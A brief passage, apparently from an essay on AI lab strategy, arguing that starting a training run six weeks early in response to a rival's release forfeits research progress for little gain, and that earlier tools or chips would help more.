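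The same reasoning should apply roughly in reverse when a rival's release makes a company hurry. If the company starts a training run six weeks early and changes nothing else, it gives up six weeks of discoveries and may gain only a few days. It would gain more by giving its researchers better tools or more chips earlier and keeping them supplied.
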